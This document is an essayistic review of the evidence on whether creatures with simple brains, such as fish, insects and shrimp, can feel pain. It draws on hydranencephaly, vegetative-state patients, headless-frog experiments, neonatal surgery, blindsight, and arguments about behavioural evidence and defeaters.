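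Even if Roger's brain had reorganised, the lost regions were not essential, since another part of the brain had taken over their function. But that part may well have been other cortex. His thalamus and brainstem were largely intact, and so was most of the cortex that processes touch. The researchers tried to find out which regions were active when he was in pain, but he moved too much in the scanner. His case is therefore good evidence against saying that an animal cannot suffer because it lacks an insula or an anterior cingulate, but weak evidence that an animal can suffer with no cortex at all.

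The children whose brains are most like a fish's cannot report whether they feel pain, and the people whose reports we can trust most have the most cortex. Researchers therefore have to rely on a theory of how brains produce feeling, and the two main theories in this dispute imply opposite conclusions about these children.

### The brainstem theory

Sal-Sarria and colleagues hold that basic feeling comes from two systems in the upper brainstem. One is the ascending reticular activating system, a network of cell groups that keeps the rest of the brain awake. In the 1940s, researchers found that stimulating it in cats switched the cortex to a waking pattern of activity, and damage to it can cause coma. The other is the periaqueductal gray, a column of cells around a fluid channel in the midbrain. It receives injury signals from the spinal cord, can dampen them, and helps to organise crying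 out, fleeing and freezing. On this theory, it also makes experience pleasant or unpleasant.

The main evidence comes from injuries to the periaqueductal gray. Large injuries on both sides remove nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several mammals and in a few recorded human cases, and smaller ones can leave an animal awake but without emotional expression. These results show that the brainstem is necessary for the signs of feeling in creatures that also have a cortex, but not that it is sufficient by itself. The question, as described in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, is whether the lower brain merely powers the cortex or can sustain basic consciousness alone. Because the periaqueductal gray controls crying out and defensive movement, damage there might also remove the expression of pain but leave some of the feeling.

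Correlations between brain activity and consciousness do not help much either. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, finds that the functions of the cortex, the lower brain and the cerebellum all correlate with consciousness, and that altering any part of the brain may alter experience. The cerebellum also complicates the interpretation of hydranencephaly, because it was intact in the child whose scans Merker reproduces. Even if she could feel, her brainstem may not have produced that feeling by itself.

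The biggest problem for the brainstem theory is that adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state. Merker proposes that an adult's brainstem has developed with constant input from the cortex, and that losing this input disrupts it. The brainstem of a child with hydranencephaly developed without that input. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, fish are like these children in this respect, because a fish's brainstem has never had input from a cortex.

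Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, accept that the children probably have basic feelings of comfort and distress, which they argue work as an alarm. But they think that focused attention and more complex kinds of consciousness need the cortex. They cite an experiment in which stimulating part of the thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys reacted to painful stimuli but were not alert enough for tasks that require attention. The experiment separates basic wakefulness from attention, but it does not show that the cortex is unnecessary for either, because the monkeys' cortex was intact and the stimulation may have roused it.

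If basic pain works as an alarm, it has to interrupt whatever the animal is doing. Newen and Montemayor describe basic feelings as taking over the whole body to prevent serious harm. A faint pain would do this badly, unless everything else the creature felt was fainter still. So even if basic pain lacks the thoughts and memories that the cortex adds, there is no strong reason to think it hurts much less.

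### The theory of layered circuits

Key and colleagues argue that a brain feels pain only if it keeps track of its own processing of injury signals. They call the circuits that would do this forward models. A forward model receives a copy of the signal *S* that enters a pathway and computes a prediction, *P* = *f*(*S*), of the pathway's response. Another circuit, the comparator, subtracts this prediction from the real response, *R*. The error, *R* − *P*, goes back to the model, which adjusts *f* to improve the next prediction.

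One such model is not enough, since the cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people can be conscious without a cerebellum. Key and colleagues therefore require a second model that predicts the output of the first, draws on information from the rest of the brain, and broadcasts its predictions widely. The group argues that any creature capable of pain must have separate brain regions for the separate computations, suitable connections between those regions, and processing in the right order at the right time.

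Key and colleagues then look for this arrangement in the fruit fly. A fly larva escapes from a harmful stimulus by bending and rolling, and its nerve cord can drive this movement without the brain. Adult flies can also avoid harmful stimuli without a brain, though brain circuits adjust these responses. When a fly learns to avoid a smell that came with a harmful stimulus, certain neurons compare the incoming harm signal with what the fly has already learned and send the difference as a teaching signal. That is close to a comparator, but they say it does not qualify because it mixes information about smell with information about harm and sits inside the circuit it would have to monitor. They found no region of the fly's brain that receives a full copy of another region's output, as a real comparator would have to.

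This is the most carefully worked out argument that insects feel no pain, and it does not depend on how few neurons they have, because a small brain could in principle contain two forward models and their comparators. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support the idea that having few neurons makes pain faint.

The weakest step is the claim that every creature capable of pain needs these circuits. Key and colleagues support it by noting that damage to such circuits in the human cortex disturbs pain. That is evidence about how humans produce pain, and other brains might do it differently. They also treat all the stages they describe as preconscious and leave open what would make the final prediction conscious. It is hard to be sure that feeling requires these circuits when nobody knows how they produce it.

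Few other researchers would treat the requirement as settled. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, cite a review that found at least 29 theories of consciousness, each with its own conception of consciousness. They conclude that the field has no good way to choose between theories. Key and colleagues also say that the fly's wiring was not fully known in 2021, and the full map of an adult fly's brain came three years later. Key and colleagues call their conclusion "defeasible", meaning that new evidence could overturn it, and they address it to people who claim to have enough evidence that insects feel. Someone who relies on their argument should be about as confident as they are, which is far below 99.9 per cent.

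The theory also implies that if a child's remaining cortex cannot support the two layers of models, she feels no pain, however much she cries. Someone who uses the theory to dismiss pain in flies satisfies the symmetry principle only if they also accept this conclusion about the child, lowering the estimate for both.

### Whether another structure could do the cortex's work

Key and colleagues require only the right computations for pain, not a cortex. They think the burden of proof for claiming that pain requires a cortex would be extremely high. Newen and Montemayor likewise expect quite different brain structures to produce consciousness in birds and fish. So the main parties agree that another structure could in principle replace the cortex, but disagree about what it would have to do.

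| Theory | What pain requires | Children with hydranencephaly | Fish | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and colleagues | Two layers of circuits that model the brain's own processing | Only if the remaining cortex supplies them | No | No, if their wiring is like the fruit fly's |
| Merker | A hub in the upper brainstem that joins information about surroundings, needs and possible actions | Yes | Probably | Only if another structure does the same job |
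| Sal-Sarria and colleagues | An arousal system and the periaqueductal gray | Yes | Probably | Only if other structures do the same job |

The entries for fish reflect shared anatomy. The children keep a vertebrate brainstem, and Merker argues that its central hub is far older than the mammalian cortex. If that hub can produce pain in a child, it is natural to infer that the corresponding parts of a trout's brain can do the same. Key denies that fish feel pain. His paper with Zalucki and Brown describes part of the fish midbrain as "non-feeling", even though several kinds of sensory information come together there. They also point out that removing the same region in rodents and primates only modestly affects vision, whereas damage to the human visual cortex causes blindness. But in those mammals the cortex has taken over much of vision, so the findings are weak evidence about what the region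 does in an animal without a cortex. Vision may also differ from pain.

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that if the midbrain is enough for experience, insects may have experience too, because the insect central complex resembles the vertebrate midbrain. Their argument requires both that the human brainstem can produce feeling by itself and that the central complex resembles it in the respects that matter. Children with hydranencephaly provide some evidence, but only for the first claim. Insects and vertebrates did not inherit a midbrain from a common ancestor, so the resemblance is in function, and nobody knows which functions produce feeling. For shrimp, researchers would have to make the same case about much less studied structures.

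An example with invented numbers shows how much the children's behaviour should change the view of someone who doubts that animals without a cortex feel pain. Suppose this person begins 95 per cent sure that pain requires a cortex. After allowing for the chance that reflexes or spared tissue explain the children's behaviour, they judge it four times as likely if pain does not require a cortex. The odds that pain requires a cortex then fall from 19:1 to 19:4, a probability of about 83 per cent. Suppose they also think that, if pain needs no cortex, the chance of feeling it is 80 per cent for fish and 25 per cent for insects. The probability of pain then rises from 4 per cent to about 14 per cent for fish, and from just over 1 per cent to about 4 per cent for insects.

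Both probabilities more than triple, but this person still thinks each animal probably doesn't feel pain. To raise the probabilities further, they would need evidence from the animals or better evidence about the children. Scans matched to sensory tests would help most, because they could show whether children with almost no working cortex still respond selectively to injury.

Merker also thinks that a jellyfish probably has no experience, because its nerve net lacks the specific arrangement that consciousness requires, not because it is simple. In his theory, a small nervous system with the right arrangement could be conscious. If he is right, to find out whether a shrimp feels pain we would need to know how its brain brings together information about injury, needs and possible actions, rather than how many neurons it has or whether it has a cortex.

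## Humans who react to harm and may feel nothing

A sceptic can accept that the crying of children with hydranencephaly is some evidence of pain and still point to other humans who react to harm but probably feel nothing. People with a complete spinal injury jerk their legs away from a pinprick. Some patients under general anaesthesia move when the surgeon cuts. Patients in a vegetative state may grimace, and infants born without a forebrain may cry. Doctors have often been confident that none of these people are in pain, as some are about children with hydranencephaly. How far to trust that judgement depends on how they reached it. They could ask some of these patients, but for the others they relied on a theory of the brain.

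### Spinal injury and anaesthesia

When an injury severs the spinal cord completely, signals from the legs no longer reach the brain. A pinprick can still make the leg pull back, because the circuit for withdrawal lies in the cord below the injury, but the person reports feeling nothing. The biologist Thomas Huxley used such patients in an 1874 lecture to argue that purposeful-looking movements can occur without feeling.

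When a spinal cord injury has cut the brain off from the legs, the legs can still react to harm while the person reports feeling nothing. This is the sceptic's best case, because the evidence is the person's own word. But that report comes from the brain, and if the lower part of the cord had feelings of its own, it could not report them. Few people take that possibility seriously. Still, the human spinal cord has roughly 200 million neurons, about two hundred times as many as a honeybee's brain, so the number of neurons is no reason to dismiss it.

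Movement under anaesthesia is so common that anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. Experiments on rats and goats in the 1990s showed that these drugs prevent movement mainly by acting on the spinal cord, so a patient who moves may still be unconscious. *Pain Perception in Disorders of Consciousness* (Demertzi, Racine and colleagues, 2012) likewise concludes that neither movement nor changes such as a faster heartbeat reliably indicate consciousness.

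Patients usually wake up and say that they felt nothing, but anaesthetics also block memory, so these reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers can test for awareness during anaesthesia by tightening a cuff on one arm before giving a muscle relaxant, which keeps the drug out of the hand, and then asking the patient to squeeze. Lennertz and colleagues did this in 2023 with 338 young adults who had just had a breathing tube inserted, and 11 per cent responded. Most patients did not respond, so reactions without awareness are probably common under anaesthesia, but a patient who remembers no pain may still have felt some.

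### The headless frog

Nineteenth-century physiologists argued over whether a spinal cord alone could feel. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains, watched which abilities disappeared, and concluded that animals perceive with their cerebral lobes. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger challenged him with experiments on decapitated frogs. When Pflüger put acid on a headless frog's thigh, the frog wiped it off with the foot on that side. When he cut off that foot, the frog tried and failed to reach the spot, then used its other foot.

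Key and colleagues report that Pflüger's headless frogs also made restless movements, which he attributed to discomfort. When he pulled a frog's paw, it hid the paw under its belly and crouched. Headless and intact frogs reacted similarly to a flame on the skin. Pflüger inferred that the pain must arise below the cut.

Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, replied with what became known as his cooking test. According to the encyclopedia entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold*, he slowly heated a brainless frog in water, and because the frog did not react, he argued that there was no "spinal cord soul". This was weak evidence because Pflüger's frogs had reacted to a flame, so Goltz may only have shown that the spinal cord does not respond to gradual warming.

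Goltz also found that frogs without a forebrain ignored prey even when starved, and stayed motionless for long periods. He concluded that an animal's failure to respond to a stimulus suggests that it does not feel it, but that a response is not evidence either way. Key and colleagues point out that this is in tension with how Flourens and Goltz located perception in the forebrain. Both noted which behaviours vanished without it, so they too had treated behaviour as a sign of feeling.

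In *The curious case of the decapitated frog*, the philosopher Alexander Klein explains why the dispute lasted so long. Pflüger's ally George Henry Lewes held that purposive behaviour is a mark of consciousness, which makes a headless frog conscious. People who found that absurd could deny that purposive behaviour is such a mark, but Huxley showed that this brought them close to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on what we do. If a frog can choose another foot without feeling anything, it is hard to say what feeling adds when a person does the same. Both sides could accept every experiment. Nobody ever showed that the frog felt nothing, and Klein concludes that the dispute ended because one set of intuitions supported a more fruitful research programme in physiology.

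The frog still matters because doctors use a similar behaviour as a sign of awareness. To examine an unresponsive patient, a doctor presses hard on a fingernail or above the eye. Demertzi and colleagues list three kinds of movement that may follow: a slow, stereotyped bending or stretching of the limbs, withdrawal of the limb, and localisation, in which another limb reaches over and touches the place that hurts. Doctors regard only localisation as purposeful, and Pflüger's frog would pass this test without a brain.

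The human spinal cord cannot produce localisation alone, so localisation is a reasonable test for humans. To use it on another species, we would first need to know what that species can do without its brain. A trout rubbing its lips and a prawn grooming its antenna are localising, so this behaviour is somewhat weaker evidence of pain than it first appears. The same doubt applies to simple learning. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues showed that rats with severed spinal cords can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock, even though the brain receives no signal from the leg.

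### Grimacing in the vegetative state

The most influential account of the vegetative state is *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* (1994), by the Multi-Society Task Force on PVS, a panel representing five American medical societies. It defined the state as one of "complete unawareness of the self and the environment". According to Monti's *Cognition in the Vegetative State* (2012), the panel held that patients who pull away from a pinprick, grimace or cry do not necessarily perceive pain. Demertzi and colleagues add that the panel ruled out pain in these patients altogether, and so made no recommendations for managing it.

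The panel's reason was that a grimace can occur by reflex, through pathways beneath the cortex. The review *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* notes that, as a result, doctors can still diagnose a patient as unaware if grimacing at a harmful stimulus is the only possible sign of awareness.

Infants with anencephaly, who are born without a forebrain and usually die within days, also grimace and cry, so these reactions do not need a cortex. Using the infants to support the panel, as examples of reaction without pain, assumes that the brainstem theory is false, because that theory holds that feeling comes from the same part of the brain as the reactions. The infants cannot tell us whether they feel pain, and none will grow up to do so.

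Howsepian, in *The 1994 Multi-Society Task Force consensus statement on the persistent vegetative state*, accuses the panel of a similar leap. He says that within one paragraph it goes from describing patients as "without detectable awareness" to treating them as unconscious. But a person can be conscious without anyone being able to detect it. The panel also cites a definition of unconsciousness as the inability to experience one's surroundings. Howsepian rejects this definition because a dreaming person may be conscious but unable to experience their surroundings.

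#### What doctors believe

Demertzi, Schnakers and Ledoux (2009), in *Different beliefs about pain perception in the vegetative and minimally conscious states*, surveyed 2,059 European medical and paramedical professionals. Of these, 56 per cent of doctors and 68 per cent of paramedical staff said that patients in a vegetative state can feel pain. Nearly all said the same of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so the survey did not measure how sure they were.

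Evidence about pain was probably not the only influence on these answers. Sixty-four per cent of religious respondents said yes, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In a later paper, Demertzi and colleagues compared respondents' views on pain with their views on ending treatment. Of those who thought that vegetative patients feel no pain, 77 per cent accepted withdrawing treatment, compared with 59 per cent of those who thought that the patients do feel pain. Believing that a patient feels nothing may make withdrawal easier to accept, or people who already accept withdrawal may find that belief more comfortable. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

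#### What brain scans add

Brain scans give the panel some support. In a 2002 study that Monti describes, Steven Laureys and colleagues gave strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm of 15 vegetative patients. The midbrain, the thalamus and the first cortical area for touch became more active, but the other areas that respond in healthy people did not, and the active part of the cortex seemed disconnected from the rest. Another team scanned seven patients whose brains had been starved of oxygen and found activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate as well. In a later study, the brains of five minimally conscious patients responded much as those of healthy people do.

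Many researchers take the missing activity to mean that vegetative patients do not find the stimulus unpleasant. Monti is more careful, because scientists dispute whether activity in these regions is specific to pain. Roger's case is another reason for caution, because he rated ice water as agonising after losing nearly all of his insula and anterior cingulate. If a person can suffer without these regions, inactivity there is weak evidence that a patient does not suffer. The loss of connection across the whole cortex is a better reason to doubt that the patient suffers, but only if pain needs the cortex.

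Opinion has since moved towards allowing for some pain. Wade and Hanrahan (2025), in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, agree with the panel that grimacing and groaning are automatic, but conclude that unconscious patients who show these behaviours probably have an unpleasant experience. They think this experience lasts only as long as the behaviour, and that the patient neither understands nor remembers it. Their reasons are that the lower brain has extensive, damage-resistant networks for handling injury signals and that painkillers reduce the behaviours.

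The argument from painkillers is the weakest of these. Morphine weakens withdrawal reflexes even in animals with severed spinal cords, so a patient who grimaces less after a dose may only have weaker reflexes. The same doubt applies to the trout that rubbed their lips less after morphine. The argument from the lower brain is better but depends on the brainstem theory. Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, are less committed. They think doctors should estimate a probability of pain from how well the patient's brain still combines information, because a response to injury is not enough on its own to show pain.

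### When doctors were confident and wrong

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies after giving them a drug that stopped them moving but little or no anaesthetic. They feared that anaesthetics would kill such fragile patients. Many also believed that newborns felt no pain, or that the pain did not matter because they would not remember it. One argument that they felt no pain was that their nerves lacked a full coating of myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. People who argued this way readily inferred a lack of pain from a simpler nervous system, even in humans.

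K. J. S. Anand and Paul Hickey challenged these beliefs in a 1987 review, *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*. They noted that the nerve fibres that carry pain signals have little or no myelin in adults too. In a trial published the same year, Anand and two other colleagues studied premature babies having heart surgery. All the babies received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and half also received the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies who did not get fentanyl released far more stress hormones and had more complications afterwards.

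Practice changed quickly, and rightly, since the babies did better. But releasing stress hormones is a bodily reaction, like a faster heartbeat, and it can happen in lightly anaesthetised adults too. The trial therefore showed that newborns needed proper anaesthesia, but it didn't directly show that they felt pain.

In 2015 Sezgi Goksan and colleagues scanned the brains of ten newborns and ten adults while applying a mild pinprick to the foot. The adults responded in 20 brain regions, and the babies responded in all of these except the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers concluded that newborn pain probably resembles adult pain. But these regions also respond to things other than pain, so the scans are no more decisive for newborns than for vegetative patients. The case for pain is still stronger in newborns than in vegetative patients, because a newborn has a working cortex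 that already contains nearly all its neurons, and within a couple of years the child will be able to say that something hurts.

#### A consistent sceptic

The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire was one of the few scientists to apply strict skepticism about pain to humans. In *Can fetuses feel pain?* (*British Medical Journal*, 2006), he argued that the pathways for injury signals are complete by about 26 weeks of pregnancy, but that pain also requires a mind, which develops after birth as the child interacts with carers. He was writing about fetuses, but his reasoning implies that newborns do not feel pain as older children do. His argument satisfies the symmetry principle because it rules out pain in any creature without such a mind, whatever its species.

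Derbyshire later changed his view. In *Reconsidering fetal pain* (2020), he and John Bockmann argued that a fetus might have an immediate, unreflective kind of pain, possibly from as early as 12 weeks, when the connections between the thalamus and the cortex are still very immature. If pain doesn't require reflection, the inability of fish or shrimp to reflect is no reason to deny that they feel it. In *Consciousness, cortical function, and pain perception in nonverbal humans* (2007), Anand welcomed Merker's brainstem theory because it helps to explain pain both in babies with an immature cortex and in patients whose cortex no longer works properly.

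#### Covert awareness

Doctors have also been wrong about some patients who showed no awareness. Monti reports that up to 40 per cent of diagnoses of the vegetative state may be mistaken, and that in one large study every misdiagnosed patient had a physical disability that made responding difficult. Wade and Hanrahan dispute the figure because patients' alertness varies from day to day. More careful bedside examination would have corrected many of these errors.

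Other patients are aware but never show it at the bedside. *Can they Feel?* (Graham, 2018) describes experiments in which researchers asked patients in a scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home for 30 seconds, and then to relax. Of those diagnosed as vegetative, 17 to 19 per cent produced the right brain activity at the right times. A few then used this method to answer questions correctly, such as whether their name was John. In the largest study, reported in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands. Sixty of them, or 25 per cent, followed instructions in a scanner or while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The 241 patients included some who were minimally conscious, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

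Monti says the error is to treat a lack of evidence for awareness as proof that a patient is unaware. Graham argues that covertly aware patients can probably feel pain as well. If so, some people whom doctors believed incapable of suffering have had medical procedures without pain relief, and perhaps worse. Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues (2007), in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage*, suggest that patients who die after doctors stop giving them food and water may feel raw thirst without being able to reflect on it.

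#### How much the record proves

Experts have confidently denied pain in beings that cannot speak, and been wrong. This history supports a modest version of the argument that today's denials about shrimp may be wrong too.

People retell the cases where feeling was wrongly denied and forget the denials that were right, such as the denial that a paralysed person feels a pinprick on the foot. If most later physiologists are correct, Pflüger made the opposite mistake and saw pain where there was none. The mistaken denials also concerned complex brains. A covertly aware patient has enough working cortex to understand an instruction and follow it for half a minute, so these patients do not show that a brain like a shrimp's can feel anything. They were also misjudged because they lay still, whereas a shrimp reacts and the question is whether it feels anything when it does.

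The record is more useful as evidence about how confident we should be in such judgments. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure expects to be wrong once in a thousand judgments of that kind. Doctors have made only a handful of confident judgments that a whole group of humans feels nothing, and they were almost certainly wrong about newborns and about the awareness of perhaps one in six vegetative patients. Both groups were humans whom doctors could examine every day, so our judgments about crustaceans are unlikely to be much more reliable.

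### Flexible behaviour without experience

The cases so far mostly involve simple reactions. A more ambitious sceptic cites blindsight to argue that even flexible, intelligent behaviour can occur without experience. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view. When researchers ask them to guess what is there, they often do much better than chance at identifying an object's position, its direction of movement or the angle of a line.

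In *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* (2008), the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson asks whether bees might be "natural zombies", animals that use their senses intelligently but experience nothing. He starts with the theory that an experience is conscious if it represents the world and is available in the right way to the creature's beliefs and desires. Many philosophers like this theory partly because it seems to allow consciousness in animals that cannot think about their own minds. But the theory also has to count blindsight as unconscious, even though blindsight represents the world too. Allen-Hermanson argues that any version strict enough to exclude blindsight will also exclude most animals other than mammals. He thinks bees may have simple beliefs and desires and still see only as a blindsighted person does.

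Defenders of animal experience often reply that blindsight is far less useful than ordinary sight. Patients normally have to be prompted, and a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the field, because they are unaware of it. Bees look for flowers without prompting. This reply is good but incomplete, because some unprompted behaviour does survive in blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man known as TN whose strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked along a cluttered corridor without a stick and avoided every obstacle.

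The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is poor conscious vision, in which patients have faint experiences but are reluctant to describe them as seeing. If he is right, blindsight is not an example of perception without experience. Researchers still disagree about this, and that disagreement alone makes blindsight a weak basis for certainty about bees.

It is also a large step from sight to pain. A close equivalent of blindsight for pain would be a person who felt nothing from an injury yet rested it, guarded it for days and weighed it against other needs. No such patient is well known. People with a complete spinal injury keep reflexes in their legs but lose feeling and longer-term protection. Their legs still withdraw from a pinprick, but they often get pressure sores because nothing prompts them to shift their weight. The comparison is imperfect because the injury cuts off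 the whole brain from the legs, including any unconscious processing that might have protected them.

Even if Allen-Hermanson is right that bees are natural zombies, his argument would apply equally to a person who had a bee's brain and behaved as flexibly as a bee.

### Which reactions still count

A behaviour is weaker evidence of pain if it occurs about as readily without feeling as with it. How much weaker depends on how sure we are that feeling was absent, and we are much surer that a paralysed person feels nothing in their leg than that a grimacing patient feels nothing.

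| Reaction | Where it occurs with feeling absent or in doubt | Weight as evidence of pain in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling away or thrashing | Below a spinal injury; under anaesthesia; in headless frogs | Very little |
| Faster heartbeat or stress hormones | Under anaesthesia | Very little |
| Calming down after morphine | Reflexes of animals with severed spinal cords | Little, since morphine also weakens reflexes |
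| Learning to avoid a shock | Rats with severed spinal cords | Little for the simplest learning |
| Grimacing or crying | Vegetative state; anencephaly | Uncertain, because nobody knows whether these humans feel |
| Wiping or rubbing the injured place | Headless frogs | Some, especially if it continues long after the injury |
| Giving up food, shelter or safety according to what is at stake | No clear human case; blindsight suggests it is possible | The most |

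These cases therefore weaken the evidence from trout more than the evidence from hermit crabs, which endured stronger shocks to keep a better shell. They do the most damage to Adelstein's argument from behaviour, which cites fish that thrash as they suffocate and lobsters that struggle in boiling water, because violent struggling is the kind of reaction that bodies most clearly produce without feeling. Lobsters may still feel pain, but their struggling is weak evidence of it, so the case for their pain has to rest on other evidence.

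The human comparison needs a similar adjustment. If the imagined human only recoils, the reaction resembles that of a paralysed patient's leg, and a doctor could be fairly confident that the person felt little or no pain. If the person guards the wound for hours, and will bear the injury to keep a good shelter but not a poor one, none of the cases here justifies that confidence.

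## Whether being human is a relevant difference

Suppose the imagined person guards the wound for hours, and will bear the injury to keep a good shelter but not a poor one. A sceptic can agree that we should hesitate to call this person's pain mild, and still be sure that a shrimp's pain is mild, because the person is human and the shrimp is not. This reply rejects the third step of the human comparison, the claim that there is no relevant difference between them.

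Being human is normally excellent evidence that a creature can suffer, because nearly every human has a human brain. But the person in Adelstein's example lacks the usual brain, so being human is evidence of pain only to the extent that this person keeps whatever makes the rest of us feel it. It is still a good deal of evidence for a child with hydranencephaly, who usually keeps a human brainstem, but not for a person with an insect's wiring.

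### Like effects and like causes

In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2017), the philosopher Michael Tye defends inferring an animal's feelings from its behaviour. He borrows Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same kinds of effect as far as we can. When a woman burns her hand, pain makes her nurse it and avoid the stove. If an animal reacts to injury in much the same way, Tye holds that we may infer that pain is the cause there too, unless we find a defeater that cancels this evidence. He applies the rule to hermit crabs and concludes that we should prefer the view that they feel pain.

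Under Tye's rule, researchers presume that an animal is conscious until they find a reason to doubt it. Colin Klein, in a review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, objects that Tye ignores a rival rule from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who told researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Researchers who follow Morgan presume that the animal is not conscious until they find a reason to believe it is. Klein thinks Morgan's rule has held back the study of animals, but many people who study animal behaviour still accept it.

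The comparison with simple-brained humans challenges anyone who applies Tye's rule to humans and Morgan's to shrimp. Klein gives a good defence of doing so. If Adam writhes on the ground clutching his ankle, we infer that he is in pain. Because Adam is very like us, we already have many reasons to think he can have experiences, so his writhing only has to show which experience he is having. A shrimp's writhing would have to show that it has experiences at all. This is a fair reason to treat Adam and the shrimp differently, but a much weaker reason to treat the simple-brained person and the shrimp differently, because our confidence about Adam rests largely on his brain being like ours.

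Tye's rule also requires like effects, and there is little evidence of them in the shrimp that people farm most. *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?* (Comstock 2022) notes that people harvested more than 160 billion whiteleg shrimp in a year, yet a major review of sentience in decapods cited only two studies of their family. In one, researchers cut off the eyestalks of whiteleg shrimp, a common hatchery procedure. Shrimp without an anaesthetic swam erratically, recoiled and groomed the injury, but shrimp treated with lidocaine did not. Comstock points out that the drug may have made the shrimp less alert in general. Clove oil, another anaesthetic, makes the same species lose its balance and stop moving.

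Comstock also criticises the review for using "low confidence" both where nobody had looked for a sign of pain and where researchers had looked and not found it. He suggests a plus for evidence in favour, a minus for evidence against and a zero for no evidence. Until researchers fill in more of the zeros, nobody can say in much detail how a whiteleg shrimp responds to injury, so nobody can say how the imagined human should respond either.

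### What counts as a defeater

Schukraft gives a clear example of a defeater. If we opened other people's heads and found crude devices receiving signals from a robotics factory, we could no longer explain their cries by pain. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (2002) gives a subtler example of a creature that behaves as we do, but whose brain state that plays the role of pain is one that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, a process nobody feels. Block thinks this discovery would cancel, or at least weaken, our reason to think the creature conscious, though it would not prove that the creature feels nothing.

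It is less clear whether a simple brain is a defeater. Tye denies that having few neurons is one. Hermit crabs have far fewer neurons than we do but still show the complex behaviour that pain causes in us, so he sees no reason why the difference should rule out the same cause, though he grants that it might. His reply is too quick, because a small nervous system may well produce the behaviour by a simpler process that nobody would call pain, and we cannot tell from the behaviour which process is at work.

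Some facts must count as defeaters, or we would attribute pain too freely, for instance to severed spinal cords and nematode worms, which can learn to avoid harm. Tye himself denies consciousness to plants and single-celled organisms. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that nobody can decide which facts are defeaters without some theory of consciousness, which Tye hoped to avoid needing. Until we have such a theory, neither Tye nor a sceptic can show whether the large differences between insect and vertebrate brains are defeaters.

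In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Michael Tye, August 24, 2016*, Tye mentions a fish's missing cortex as a possible defeater. He rejects it in his book because children with hydranencephaly seem to have experiences. Birch sees a general principle behind this argument, that the lack of a structure is no defeater if humans who lack it are still conscious. The principle is sound, but we can use it only if we know that those humans are conscious, and critics of the evidence from hydranencephaly deny that we know this.

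Adelstein's human comparison resembles Tye's argument but is much weaker because it replaces the real children with an imaginary person. Doctors can scan the children, test their senses and discover that they respond in ways nobody expected. We can't make such discoveries about an imaginary person, so the example can show that our judgments conflict, but not that a simple brain is no defeater.

#### Cancelling evidence and opposing it

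Klein asks whether a defeater should make us agnostic or give us a positive reason to think that the animal is not conscious. The philosopher John Pollock's distinction between undercutting and rebutting defeaters answers this question. Suppose that a wall looks red. If we learn that a red lamp is shining on it, we have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is. If the decorator tells us that he painted the wall white, we have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the wall is not red.

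Anna is 99.9 per cent sure that a shrimp's pain is very faint. To base this on its simple brain, she needs rebutting evidence, meaning a theory or a body of known cases showing that pain is rarer or weaker in simple brains. If a simple brain only undercuts the evidence from behaviour, she should return to whatever she believed before she saw the shrimp recoil. That might be a low estimate, but the simplicity of the brain would not be her reason for it.

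Sceptics sometimes look for evidence against consciousness in what animals fail to do. *Can a marker approach exclude?* gives reasons to doubt that missing signs can rule out consciousness if we chose the signs from a theory or by analogy with humans, but good reasons to think they can if we chose them as evidence that consciousness is doing a particular job. For instance, if the job of pain is to make an animal protect an injury, an insect that keeps walking on a crushed leg is some evidence against pain. But Klein notes that an insect's damaged chitin, the material of its outer skeleton, does not regrow, so the insect has little to gain from protecting a ruined leg and might neglect it whether or not it hurts.

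### Shared ancestry and creatures unlike us

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that we are right to attribute minds to one another because people who behave alike have usually inherited the same underlying mechanisms. Just as two students who hand in almost identical essays probably copied from one source, two humans who nurse their wounds in the same way probably do so because they inherited the same kind of brain. Block points out that this reasoning weakens when we learn that the creatures are not closely related, or that different mechanisms produce their similar behaviour.

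By this standard, the case for pain is stronger in a child with hydranencephaly than in a shrimp, because her brainstem is part of a system that produces pain in other people. This reason is more than favouritism towards humans, and it applies in part to a trout, because the last ancestor it shares with us already had a vertebrate brain. The last common ancestor of humans and insects lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal, so bees and humans seem to have evolved much of their flexible behaviour separately.

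Separate lineages can evolve the same solution. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes independently, and both focus light through a lens. Nobody knows whether pain also evolved more than once. Block compares two computers that perform identical calculations, one using electricity and the other using a moving fluid. The fluid carries out the calculations in the second computer, but it would be silly to infer that the first one contains fluid too. Similarly, pain could make a human guard a wound while an unfelt process makes an insect guard one.

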